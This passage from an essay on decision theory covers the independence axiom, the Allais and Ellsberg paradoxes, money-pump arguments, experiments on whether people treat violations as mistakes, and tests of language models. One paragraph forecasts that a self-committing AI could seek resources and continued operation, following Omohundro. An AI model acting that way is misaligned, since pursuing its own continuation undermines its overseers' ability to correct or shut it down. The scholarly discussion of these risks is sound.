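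The first assumption is weaker than it looks. Because the payment ends the trading, the argument doesn't require a person to trust her future rationality after she has made a mistake, as critics often say such arguments do.

The argument that someone who makes both common-ratio choices is vulnerable also does not assume completeness, transitivity or a dominance principle. Gustafsson needs all three to defend the full axiom, because he also has to rule out people who are merely indifferent where the axiom requires a preference. Thornley's point about completeness applies to that defence, not to this argument.

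For Allais's main example and for Ellsberg's urn, he uses a different pump that starts with a coin. Suppose a person will receive Allais's gamble C on heads and B on tails. After the coin lands she would pay, say, 1,000 francs to swap C for D or B for A. But before the toss, the two packages offer the same chances:

| Package | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on heads, B on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
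| D on heads, A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

She can see that she will spend 1,000 francs on an equivalent package. If the trader offers to leave for 500 francs, she will pay him and end up 500 francs poorer than if she had turned down every trade.

The same scheme works against a person who follows the worst-case rule on Ellsberg's urn. Raiffa had shown that bet II on heads and III on tails gives the same even chance of $100 as bet I on heads and IV on tails. The person following the rule agrees before the toss that the two pairs are equally good, but afterwards she will pay to move from II to I or from III to IV. Her answer to Raiffa showed that she need not contradict herself, but she still pays the trader.

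### Replies to the resolute player

A resolute player refuses the trader's first demand, keeps her ticket after the draw and loses nothing. Gustafsson therefore has to show that resoluteness is not a rational defence. He finds six versions of it in the literature and rejects them all.

In the simplest version, she prefers to sell the ticket but refuses. He considers this irrational because her preference is supposed to reflect everything she cares about, including any value she puts on keeping her word to herself. A defender can point out that people who never act against their present preferences do worse over time. He replies that this was a good reason to make the plan, but isn't a reason to keep it once selling would serve her better.

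In another version, making the plan changes her preferences, and she no longer wants to sell. She avoids the loss, but one can object that she has abandoned the preferences the plan was meant to protect. That objection is fair if she comes to prefer the risky option in general. It is weaker if she still prefers $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 when she faces that choice afresh, and makes an exception only for gambles she has already planned.

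In two further versions, she keeps her preferences but also cares about sticking to plans, either as a second-order desire or because she counts doing so as part of the outcome. Gustafsson compares this to honouring a sunk cost, since having adopted a plan gives her no reason to follow it when her original reasons no longer apply. A more modest version tells her to stick to a plan only where she has no preference against it. That would not help here, because she prefers to sell.

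In the remaining version, she cannot depart from a plan once she has made it. He replies that people can always change their minds, and that any way she has of binding herself is an extra option that belongs in the description of the game. The trader could then make that option expensive. This defends his argument about preferences, which requires only one possible game with no cheap way to commit. But an agent that can bind itself for free is in little danger from traders who cannot take that ability away.

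*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, at first presented both foresight and resoluteness as protection against money pumps. Thornley commented that foresight, as usually defined, is not enough, and the post now has a note agreeing with him. Its author defended resoluteness by imagining an agent that cares about its whole course through time, so that its preference never changes along the way. This position is close to Machina's and has the same difficulty explaining why an agent should still care about possibilities that can no longer happen.

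### Paying to avoid information

An agent who violates independence and foresees her own later choices may pay to avoid information that is free and true. Suppose the owner of the ticket must make one final choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, with either payable only if she survives the first draw. If she chooses before the draw, she takes the chance of $4,000. If she hears the result first, she takes the $3,000. She therefore prefers to choose before hearing the result and, on the figures above, would pay up to $11.25 to do so.

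An expected utility maximizer in the same position would never pay to avoid the news, because at worst she could ignore it. The violator could ignore it too, but she knows she won't. A resolute player can hear the result without harm because it will not change what she does.

Ambiguity-averse agents have the same trouble when they update. The agent described earlier plans to bet on black but switches to red when it learns that the ball isn't yellow. The switch lowers its worst-case chance of winning $100 from two thirds to one third. If it judges bets by their worst-case expected winnings, it would pay up to $33.33 not to find out whether the ball is yellow.

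The news turns red's known chance of winning into an unknown one. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the agent's preferences can reasonably change, because it dislikes unknown chances and different bets now have them. They deny that a plan made knowing that news is coming must be worth the same as a one-off bet with the same payoffs.

They also reject the charge that avoiding information is irrational. They argue that the agent doesn't dislike knowledge as such, and avoids it only when it would interfere with what the agent values. This is convincing when the agent would learn the result of a coin toss it was using to even out its chances, because the result is no evidence about the urn. It is less convincing when the agent would learn that the ball is not yellow, which is direct evidence about the bet.

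In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a way to remove the conflict for the worst-case rule by restricting the agent's beliefs. The agent's set of probabilities must include every combination of a probability it allows for the news with a probability it allows for what follows. But in Ellsberg's case, this means combining a two-thirds chance of yellow with a one-third chance that a ball that isn't yellow is red, which makes the chance of red only one ninth. The agent must then treat the number of red balls as uncertain, even though it is known to be 30. The worst case for a bet on black or yellow falls to zero, so the agent no longer makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

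Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found a similar condition for another leading model of ambiguity aversion, the smooth ambiguity model. An agent that fits this model can keep to its plans while considering only what can still happen, but in fewer situations than one might expect. Alternatively, an agent can apply Machina's remedy to unknown probabilities by remembering what its plan would have earned in the cases it has ruled out, as Kosoy and Appel's agent does.

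### Single choices and missing pumps

Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected in 2008 that Allais's subjects choose only once. One thought that maximizing average winnings was the right policy for a million gambles but not for one. However, the penny game does not depend on repeated gambles. The player makes two decisions about the same switch in a single game and collects no winnings between them.

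The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that anyone with these preferences loses money. Someone who takes A in one experiment and D in another has lost nothing, because nobody linked the two choices. A critic argued at length in the comments on a later post that a preference is not a standing promise to trade. His opponent replied only that such a person would lose "one cent or two cents" in Yudkowsky's game. That loss occurs only if the person plays such a game.

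Other readers said that nobody pumps money out of people in practice. The penny game supports their point, since whoever runs it pays an average of $8,160 in prizes to collect 1.34 cents. One reader offered Yudkowsky the two cents in return for $24,000. A trader facing someone who already owns a ticket would do better, but he would have to know her preferences and trade with her between draws. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* briefly searched for experiments that pumped money out of people using Allais's gambles and found none.

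Defenders of the argument cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who got people to act as money pumps. But their subjects preferred one bet while putting a higher price on another, which is a different inconsistency from Allais's. The experiments show that traders can exploit some incoherent people, but not that they exploit people who pay for certainty.

The lack of real money pumps matters more for forecasting AI than for judging whether the preferences are irrational. On Gustafsson's assumptions, one possible game is enough to show that they are irrational. A forecast about AI needs more, because training or self-improvement can remove only losses that the agent meets or imagines. If those losses are rare and amount to a few dollars, the agent is under little pressure to change.

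### Armstrong on many gambles

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, looked for a reason to follow expected utility that does not depend on a trader. He took the agent's utility function as given and replaced independence with two other assumptions. The first is that the agent values a gamble at nearly its average when the possible results are tightly bunched around that average. The second is that the agent never prefers a gamble to getting the gamble's average value for certain.

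Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of gaining two units of utility or losing one. Its average is 0.5, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.5. A cautious agent might refuse it. But with n independent gambles of this kind, the average total grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root:

average = 0.5 × n

standard deviation = 1.5 × √n

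For 100 gambles, the average total is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, so the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 2,000. As the number of gambles grows, the spread becomes negligible relative to the average, and the agent has to value the whole collection at close to its average. Armstrong proved that it must then accept nearly all the gambles, or at least those that make up nearly all the available gain, which brings its choices close to those of an expected utility maximizer.

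This result is useful because it applies even to an agent that keeps to its plans. Such an agent considers its gambles together, and together they carry little risk, so refusing them one at a time would mean giving up an almost certain gain.

But the gambles have to be independent and similar in scale. A hundred investments that all fail in the same crash are as risky as one. Allais's prizes are also so large that nothing else in most people's lives could average them out, so the argument is weakest for the gamble where a guarantee is most tempting. It would apply better to gambles with small prizes, which people face many times.

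*On The Independence Axiom* adds that gains and losses often compound instead of adding up. Suppose each round gives a person an even chance of increasing her wealth by 50% or losing 40% of it. Her average gain is 5% a round, but one win and one loss leave her with 90% of what she had (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), and over many rounds she will almost certainly be ruined. She should therefore care about her long-run rate of growth. The example corrects anyone who equates utility with money, but it isn't an argument against maximizing expected utility, because a maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would refuse the bet for the same reason. A commenter on the post made much the same point.

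### An AI that can plan or commit

A capable AI would not lose Yudkowsky's pennies, because leaving the switch alone takes very little foresight. An AI with foresight but no way to commit itself can still lose to Gustafsson's trader, and it may pay someone to keep useful information from it. These are losses by its own standards, so an AI that could examine its own design would have some reason to prevent them.

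An AI could avoid losses from violating independence by adopting preferences that satisfy the axiom, by learning to keep to its plans, or by handing those plans to a program that it cannot interrupt. The cost argument does not favour changing preferences over the two forms of commitment. An AI that counts a secure minimum among its goals would have reason to choose commitment, which lets it keep that goal. But an agent that binds itself too tightly cannot respond to events it failed to foresee. To avoid this, an AI would need to commit to a policy that specifies what to do in each case, and no limited agent can list every case.

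Some researchers who study ideal agents think an agent that keeps to such policies is better designed. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a 2022 comment in which Scott Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it has observed that it isn't in them. An updateless agent, which chooses one policy for all the observations it might make, keeps caring about those worlds. The post concludes that expected utility describes even superintelligent AI badly. That goes too far, because showing that an AI could safely violate independence gives no reason to expect that it will. An updateless agent can also rank its policies by their expected utility, as it did in early versions of updateless decision theory.

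The cost argument therefore supports a conditional forecast. An AI that foresees its choices, cannot commit itself, and often meets games like these will lose by violating independence, so it has a reason to stop. An AI that can easily commit itself may keep accepting lower expected payoffs for certainty indefinitely. It would carry out its plans as steadily as any maximizer and could seek resources and continued operation for the same reasons, so its violations of independence would not remove the dangers that worried Omohundro.

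## Do people regard the choices as mistakes once they have seen the argument?

A choice can be a mistake even if it never costs anyone money. Someone who learns that she has added up a bill wrongly will correct the total, but if she orders tea and a friend says he would have ordered coffee, she has nothing to correct. Savage thought his preference for D was like the wrong total, and he changed it after looking at the tickets. Allais thought it was more like the order for tea. Experimenters can find out which comparison fits other people by showing them the argument and seeing whether they change their choices.

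Economists have seldom asked this question, because they usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, the economist Kirby Nielsen explains that under this approach, someone who picks apples over oranges prefers apples, and telling her she made a mistake "sounds crazy". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) nevertheless defines violating an axiom as a mistake if the person would not have violated it had she known she was doing so.

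This test can fail in two ways. People may change their choices to please the experimenter or because they heard only one side. They may also keep their choices because they did not follow the argument, as many gamblers keep betting on tails after a run of heads.

### Prepared answers and interviews

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, was the first to test this, with 38 business executives. They first made their own choices in a version of Allais's problem. MacCrimmon then gave them two written answers, supposedly from other people in a similar experiment. One answer was B and D, defended on the basis of independence, and the other was A and D, defended by appeal to the value of certainty. The executives wrote down which answer they thought was better and why. MacCrimmon repeated the exercise with small variations, then discussed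 the arguments with them in face-to-face interviews.

During the interviews the executives moved towards independence. This is the best early result for Savage's side, but Mongin points out that MacCrimmon also used the interviews to check that the executives had understood the written arguments, and they could easily have taken his explanations as reasons to change their minds. MacCrimmon also did not report how many of the executives ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted.

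In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. They also described the gambles only by their probabilities, where MacCrimmon had used numbered balls. Each of 29 people chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. In the second round, 17 of the 29 chose the Allais way, so Savage's argument had not removed the pattern. However, the prizes were imaginary and the sample was small.

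In a second study, Slovic and Tversky reversed the order, asking a new group of 39 people to rate the two arguments on a numerical scale before making the choices. The ratings and choices conflicted sharply, with one favouring Allais and the other expected utility. Slovic and Tversky drew no conclusion from the two studies together. The conflict is a problem for both sides, because it suggests that a person may find an argument convincing without acting on it. If so, neither her rating nor her choice is enough on its own to establish her considered view.

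Also in 1974, Herbert Moskowitz let his subjects discuss the arguments with each other before they chose again. Discussion removes some of the experimenter's authority but adds group pressure. By the final round, people had moved towards expected utility, but a significant share still made the Allais choices.

MacCrimmon returned to the question with Stig Larsson in 1979. They asked 19 people to choose between many pairs of gambles and then to rate a long list of general rules from 0 to 10. Some of the rules were axioms of expected utility theory, and others contradicted them, such as a rule favouring certainty. On average, people rated the certainty rule higher than the axioms. But the average ratings were above 5, so people may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

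The individual patterns in this study were also mixed. In the common-ratio gambles, 12 of the 19 people clearly violated expected utility theory, and this group rated the certainty rule notably higher than the axioms, in line with their choices. In the other example, 10 of the 19 chose as the theory requires, but on average they too preferred the certainty rule. By their own ratings, any mistake they made was in following the theory, as Savage did when he changed his mind. MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that "many careful, intelligent decision makers do seem to violate some axioms", even after reflection.

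Mongin would count only the people whose final choices fit the rules they endorse, which would strengthen Allais's experimental definition of rationality. He reports that a 2017 doctoral thesis by Vincent Eli tried a similar method. Among the people Eli classified as rational, more endorsed a rule based on certainty than one based on expected utility. Mongin thinks the result needs checking with a wider set of rules. This method has its own bias, since a person who faithfully follows a bad rule passes the test.

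### Rules that people chose for themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge the axioms before seeing any gambles where their choices might violate them. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, general rules in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, people decided, with real money at stake, whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. To detect people who would accept any rule, the researchers added a reversed version of each axiom. The reversed form of independence, for example, says that someone who prefers X to Y should prefer the mixture containing Y to the one containing X.

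Eighty-three percent of people chose to follow independence, and only 14% chose its reverse. The same people then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Of those who had endorsed independence, 75% violated it at least once. People who had endorsed an axiom were no less likely to violate it than people who had not.

In the last stage, people saw each conflict between a rule and their choices on one screen. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later tested 500 people online with a shorter version that focused on independence and its reverse.

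| Rule | Conflicts | Left both alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

Across all six axioms, people who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices usually changed their choices, and Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes. The result for independence is weaker. People changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, but in nearly half the conflicts they did neither.

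Those people left conflicts with dominance alone just as often, and Allais himself insisted on dominance, so leaving a conflict alone doesn't show that they agreed with him. Some people were probably tired, or had not understood why their choices broke the rule. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise a violation of a given axiom and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, which gave people more conflicts to resolve, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

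The revisions in favour of independence are also hard to interpret, because some people who changed their choices may just have been keeping to a rule they had already accepted. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the reversed rule in 24% of conflicts, although it is hard to think of a good reason to follow it. Online, they did so in 31%, the same share as for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the online result partly to less attentive subjects.

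The better evidence for Savage's side is that many people endorsed independence and few endorsed its reverse, which shows that the axiom appeals to people when they consider it in general terms. Allais could accept this, because a rule may seem obviously right until it requires someone to give up a guaranteed fortune, and that case may then be a reason to reject the rule. Savage also allowed that reflection could lead someone to reject the axiom.

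### Slovic and Tversky's question, with money

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated Slovic and Tversky's first study with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück, who earned about €13 on average. They displayed each gamble as a strip of 100 lottery tickets, and on tickets 26 to 100 both options in a pair paid the same. After making 30 choices, people saw their answers to the two Allais questions. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument, and those who had respected it read Allais's. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

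Before seeing the arguments, 60 people violated the principle, about equally in each direction. Afterwards 61 did, 50 of them in the pattern that Allais defended and 11 in the reverse pattern.

Humphrey and Kruse infer that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people moved from respecting the principle to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way. However, more people could have moved towards the Allais pattern than away from it. Allais's argument was given to 87 people, and 36% of them adopted his pattern. By the study's figures, at most 42 people began with that pattern, so at least 38% of them gave it up after reading Savage's argument. The two arguments therefore seem to have been about equally persuasive, and neither persuaded most of the people it was meant for.

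Savage's argument persuaded a much larger share of the people who had chosen the reverse pattern, which corresponds to B and C. At least 59% of them changed to answers that respected the principle. No one has offered a good reason for choosing B and C, and most people who chose them treated their choices as mistakes once they saw the argument.

Some people may have changed their answers for reasons other than persuasion. People often answer the same question differently the second time, and everyone in the experiment read an argument between the two rounds, so there was no control group to show how often answers would have changed without one. Pressure from the experimenter is a less likely explanation, because Kruse found in a related experiment that people switched no more often after reading only the opposing argument than after reading both arguments.

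The difference in method may explain why Humphrey and Kruse's results support Allais more than Nielsen and Rehbeck's do. Nielsen and Rehbeck used coloured circles to present independence as a general principle, with no large sum at stake. Humphrey and Kruse explained what independence meant for two particular choices, and also gave a reason for the opposite answer. This is closer to what Savage did when he reconsidered his own preferences. But their study covers only one pair of questions, and people may be easier to persuade about some gambles than others.

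### What changes the pattern

The Allais pattern is more common in some experiments than in others, which is another clue to its cause. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko found it most often in experiments with large imaginary prizes, a middle prize close to the top one, and gambles laid out as a single list of probabilities. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes it as robust, at least with the standard presentation and large gains. A critic might conclude that a preference that comes and goes with the design of the experiment is not a real preference.

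That doesn't follow for the size of the prizes. Take Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of the middle prize at 1, and let w be the utility of the top prize. The person prefers A to B if

0.99² + 0.10² × (w − 1) < 1,

which means that w is less than 2.99. She prefers D to C if

0.10² × w > 0.11²,

which means that w is greater than 1.21. She therefore chooses A and D only when w lies between those values. If the prizes are $5 and $25, her utility is probably close to proportional to money, so w is about 5 and she chooses B and D. If they are $100 million and $500 million, w might be 2, and she chooses A and D. Her attitude to risk is the same in both cases. Conversable Economist quotes Munier's remark that Allais suspected something of this kind, namely that one person's attitude to risk differs between patterns of risk.

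The effects of presentation are harder to reconcile with a preference for security. *The Effects of Problem Representation on the Sure-Thing and Substitution Principles* compares written gambles with two visual displays, a table whose column widths matched the probabilities of the events and a tube of 100 labelled balls. People violated independence and the sure-thing principle less often when they used the tables, and even less often after learning to draw the tables themselves.

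Someone who wants a guarantee can find it in the table as easily as in the text, so it is not obvious why the table should change her choices. Allais could reply that it draws her attention to the columns that differ and away from the whole set of chances he thought she should judge. That reply is less plausible for event-splitting, which rewrites a certain 100 million francs as an 11% chance of 100 million and an 89% chance of 100 million, because the guarantee is the same and the wording barely changes. Mongin notes that theorists long took such rewriting for granted, but psychologists have since found that it affects choices. To that extent, the choices seem to result from framing.

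People also choose differently when they learn about gambles by trying them. Harman et al. (2015) compare written descriptions and tables of Allais's gambles with a version in which people see no probabilities and get feedback after each choice. A difference between these formats is weak evidence of error. Someone who tries gamble B twenty times has an 82% chance of winning every time, so she may not know about the risk that Allais's prudent person wants to avoid.

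Monkeys show both of Allais's effects. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, recorded thousands of choices over several months and found violations of the independence axiom that probability weighting could explain. The monkeys did not read a written question, so awkward wording cannot be the whole cause. They presumably had not reflected on the value of security either. If people have inherited the tendency, they would make the same choice without Allais's reasons, though those reasons may still be good ones.

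### Similar choices without risk

Ryan Oprea tested a more radical explanation in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). Suppose ten of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. In one task, an ordinary lottery, a person receives the contents of a box chosen at random. In the other, which Oprea called a mirror, she receives the average of all the boxes, or $2.50 for certain. Anyone who does the calculation should value the mirror at $2.50, whatever her attitude to risk.

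Oprea's subjects tended to overvalue mirrors when few boxes contained money and to undervalue them when most did. They departed from the average in the same way with lotteries. Prospect theory attributes those departures to the weighting of probabilities, but a mirror has no probabilities to weight. The subjects who made the largest errors on mirrors also tended to show the strongest effects with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind theories like prospect theory comes from difficulty with complicated problems rather than from people's attitudes to risk.

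If this is correct, the weighting function that produces the Allais pattern describes how people miscalculate. The pattern would then be a mistake even for people who persist in it, because they would be defending a preference they do not have. But the experiment measured how people value simple gambles and did not test Allais's two pairs. The arithmetic in those pairs is also easier than it looks, since a person can see that A guarantees 100 million francs without averaging anything.

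Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected in a 2025 comment that many of Oprea's subjects had not understood the task. About 75% got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who made no errors typically valued mirrors at close to the right amount but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. A person who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value it like one, so her answer is not evidence of how people choose when there is no risk.

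Oprea has defended his interpretation. Screening out people who made errors does remove those who find the task hardest, and complexity should affect them most. But the people who passed are still the most informative group for the dispute about Allais, because they could work out an average when there was no risk and departed from it when there was. Complexity may explain many people's choices, but it explains theirs less well.

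### Ellsberg's urn

Most of this evidence, including all of Nielsen and Rehbeck's, concerns known probabilities. A person might accept Savage's argument about lottery tickets and still refuse to bet on an urn she knows little about. Ellsberg found people who kept their choices after studying the axioms, but he gave no figures, and later experimenters have mostly approached the question indirectly.

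One approach is to let people learn about the urn by observing draws. If they avoid a bet only because its odds are unknown, they should violate the sure-thing principle less often as they learn more. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports no such decrease. This result is a problem for models in which people maximize expected utility once the ambiguity is gone, but it is compatible with prospect theory, which allows them to violate independence even when they know the odds. Some apparent ambiguity aversion may therefore have the same cause as the Allais pattern.

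In *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007), Yoram Halevy had people value bets on an urn with a known mix of balls, an urn with an unknown mix, and urns whose contents depended on a first draw. In one case, an urn of ten balls was equally likely to be all red or all black. The chance of drawing red from it is exactly one half, so a bet on red is as good as the same bet on an urn with five red and five black balls. Many people valued the first bet less. Most of those who valued the two bets equally were also indifferent to ambiguity.

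This suggests that people who avoid the unknown urn have trouble combining chances that arise in stages. If so, teaching them to do it might remove the Ellsberg pattern. But Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido later found a weaker connection, so some people seem to dislike unknown odds for a different reason. Someone who dislikes an urn that may be all black could also say that she cares about the stages themselves, although the worst-case rule doesn't support that preference when she knows the odds at each stage.

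Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus found a clearer case of error in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2022). Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, puts it back, and draws again. The bet pays if the two balls have the same colour. If a share q of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)².

The second term cannot be negative, so the chance of winning is at least one half, and it is higher for any urn that is not evenly divided. In a sample of 708 Americans, 55% preferred a bet whose known odds were no better than that minimum. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does not justify this choice, because the unknown urn is at least as good in the worst case. Jabarian and Lazarus argue that misunderstanding was not the main reason for it. Their subjects seem to have avoided the unknown urn simply because its contents were unknown,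 a habit that is useful when someone else may have filled the urn unfairly but does not help in this case.

The original choices of I and IV differ from the two-ball preference, because each of the rejected bets might really have had worse odds. A person can give up the two-ball preference when she sees the formula and still choose I and IV without contradicting herself. No experiment as large as Humphrey and Kruse's has yet shown how many people would do this.

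### What an AI could learn from the choices

An AI that acts for people has to decide which of their choices express what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't settle this. They divide an agent into a reward function, R, which represents what it wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions. The observed behaviour, π, fits any pair for which

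p(R) = π.

Many pairs fit. Someone who chooses A and D could be any of the following:

- a person who wants to maximize expected utility but gives certainty too much weight;
- a person who wants a secure minimum, as Buchak describes, and pursues it perfectly;
- a person who wants nothing except to make exactly the choices she makes;
- a person who wants the opposite of what Buchak's prudent person wants, and always picks the option that is worst by her own standards.

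Watching her make more choices does not help, because each description can be adjusted to predict the same behaviour in every situation. Scientists usually deal with this by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each description, and found that this favours the wrong ones. Once a program contains the person's behaviour, it needs only a few more lines to specify that she wants to behave that way. A program for the first description must specify her values and her bias separately, so it is likely to be longer. An AI that relied on simplicity might conclude that she never makes mistakes, or that she wants to be poor.

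People infer each other's values using assumptions about what human beings tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and their result shows that an AI needs some too. The definition of a mistake in this section's experiments is one such assumption. Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly assume that people's revised choices reflect their preferences better than their first choices do. An AI that made the same assumption could treat a user's choice of D as a mistake if the user changed it after seeing Savage's table, and as a preference otherwise.

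In nearly half of the conflicts over independence in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, which would leave the AI with no instruction. In Humphrey and Kruse's study, more than a third of the people on each side changed their answers after reading the case against them. An AI that explained only Savage's argument would find more expected utility maximizers among its users than one that explained only Allais's, partly because the explanation would have changed some users' answers.

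## Do more able people and more capable AI systems violate the axioms less?

Ellsberg's list of people who violated Savage's axioms included Marschak and Savage himself, so even expert knowledge of decision theory does not prevent violations. Violations might still become rarer, on average, as ability rises. Omohundro's prediction that AIs will remove their own irrationalities also describes a trend, which researchers can now look for in language models.

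### Cognitive ability and bias

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West thought that the answers of more able people could help to decide which norms are right. Slovic and Tversky had suggested that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they should accept it. Stanovich and West extended this from understanding to intelligence. If more able people are more likely to give the answer that experimenters call correct, that is some evidence for the experimenters' norm, and if they are not, the experimenters may have applied the wrong norm, as Cohen alleged. The evidence is modest at best, because more able people have usually also had more schooling in the norms.

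In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West compared students' biases with their scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and listed what they and others had found. Students with higher scores were better at judging whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was hard to believe, and they showed less hindsight bias. But they were about as likely as other students to let an irrelevant number affect their estimates, to keep spending on something because they had already spent money on it, and to neglect base rates in problems like the one about the cabs. The certainty effect, the listed bias closest to the Allais pattern, was also unrelated to ability.

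Framing effects were unrelated to ability when each student saw only one description of a choice, but more able students showed them less when everyone saw both. Stanovich and West argued that to avoid a bias, a person must know the relevant rule, notice that her first answer conflicts with it, and be able to replace that answer. Greater ability doesn't help a student who sees only one description, because nothing shows her that her answer conflicts with the rule.

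The certainty effect may persist among able people because neither of Allais's questions looks suspicious on its own. Allais could give a simpler explanation, that wanting a guarantee is a taste able people have as often as anyone else. The lack of a correlation between ability and the effect fits both explanations.

Shane Frederick found a clearer connection with risk-taking in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). He measured ability with three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Frederick compared the choices of people who answered all three correctly with those of people who answered none correctly.

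| Choice | Gambled, none correct | Gambled, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $100 for certain, or a 75% chance of gaining $200 | 19% | 38% |
| Lose $100 for certain, or a 75% chance of losing $200 | 54% | 31% |

In both choices, the high scorers more often took the option with the better average payoff. The low scorers avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did, while the high scorers treated the two cases much more alike. Most high scorers still chose a certain $100 over a gamble worth $150 on average, which the axioms allow. Frederick's results show that more able people choose higher average payoffs more often, which is different from satisfying independence.

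Some of the difference may be due to carelessness. Ola Andersson and colleagues tested this on a broad sample of Danes in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* (2016), using two kinds of choice lists. Random answers would look like caution on the first kind and boldness on the second. Less able people appeared more risk-averse than others on the first kind and less risk-averse on the second. Ability seemed to reduce random choices without changing people's attitude to risk. An able person's answers should therefore fit her own decision rule more closely, whether that rule is expected utility or Buchak's.

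Huck and Müller's study of the Dutch population gives the most direct evidence on Allais's own problem. People with little education and unemployed people violated the theory much more often than average, and the students in the study's laboratory sample violated it less often than the general population. These results support the view that violations are errors better than Stanovich and West's result does, although education is only a rough guide to ability, and students may be more used to such questions.

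### Consistency and wealth

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman measured how consistently people choose. More than 1,100 Dutch adults each divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at changing prices. Each time, one of the two accounts paid out, and both were equally likely to be chosen.

Suppose $1 of payout costs one token in either account and a person has 40 tokens. She chooses $10 from the red account and $30 from the blue, although she could have had $28 from red and $8 from blue for 36 tokens. Later, red payouts cost three tokens per dollar and she has 92 tokens. She chooses $28 from red and $8 from blue, although her earlier choice would have cost only 60 tokens. The two decisions contradict each other. The contradiction would disappear if her first budget were about 10% smaller, because she could not have afforded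 the option she passed over. Her consistency score is therefore 0.90, where 1 means no contradictions.

The average score was about 0.88. People with more education and higher incomes scored higher. Among households with similar incomes and education, those that scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more wealth. The result suggests that people who choose inconsistently in an experiment also tend to make costly decisions outside it, though careful people may both answer consistently and save more.

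A person gets a perfect score of 1 if some consistent ranking, in which more money is better, explains all her choices. The score therefore does not measure violations of independence. Buchak's prudent person has such a ranking, so she would score 1 even though she chooses A and D. Choi and colleagues' result is good evidence that consistency makes people richer, but it does not show that following expected utility makes them richer than following other consistent rules.

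*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter tests to similar investment choices. It found that people's choices fitted expected utility as well when they did not know the probabilities as when they did, which is surprising if ambiguity aversion is strong and widespread. But rival theories had more to explain when the probabilities were unknown, and the fit varied a lot from person to person, so the average may hide many people who choose as Ellsberg described.

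### Reasoning before answering

A language model can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects compliance with four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned first scored higher across several families and sizes, while those that answered at once often failed even basic requirements.

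The more detailed measurements come from Qwen3-4B, a small model made by Alibaba. When it reasoned, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded that sum. It also gave probabilities weights close to their actual values. An agent with such weights has no reason to make the choices typical of the Allais paradox, because it gives a percentage point near certainty no more weight than any other.

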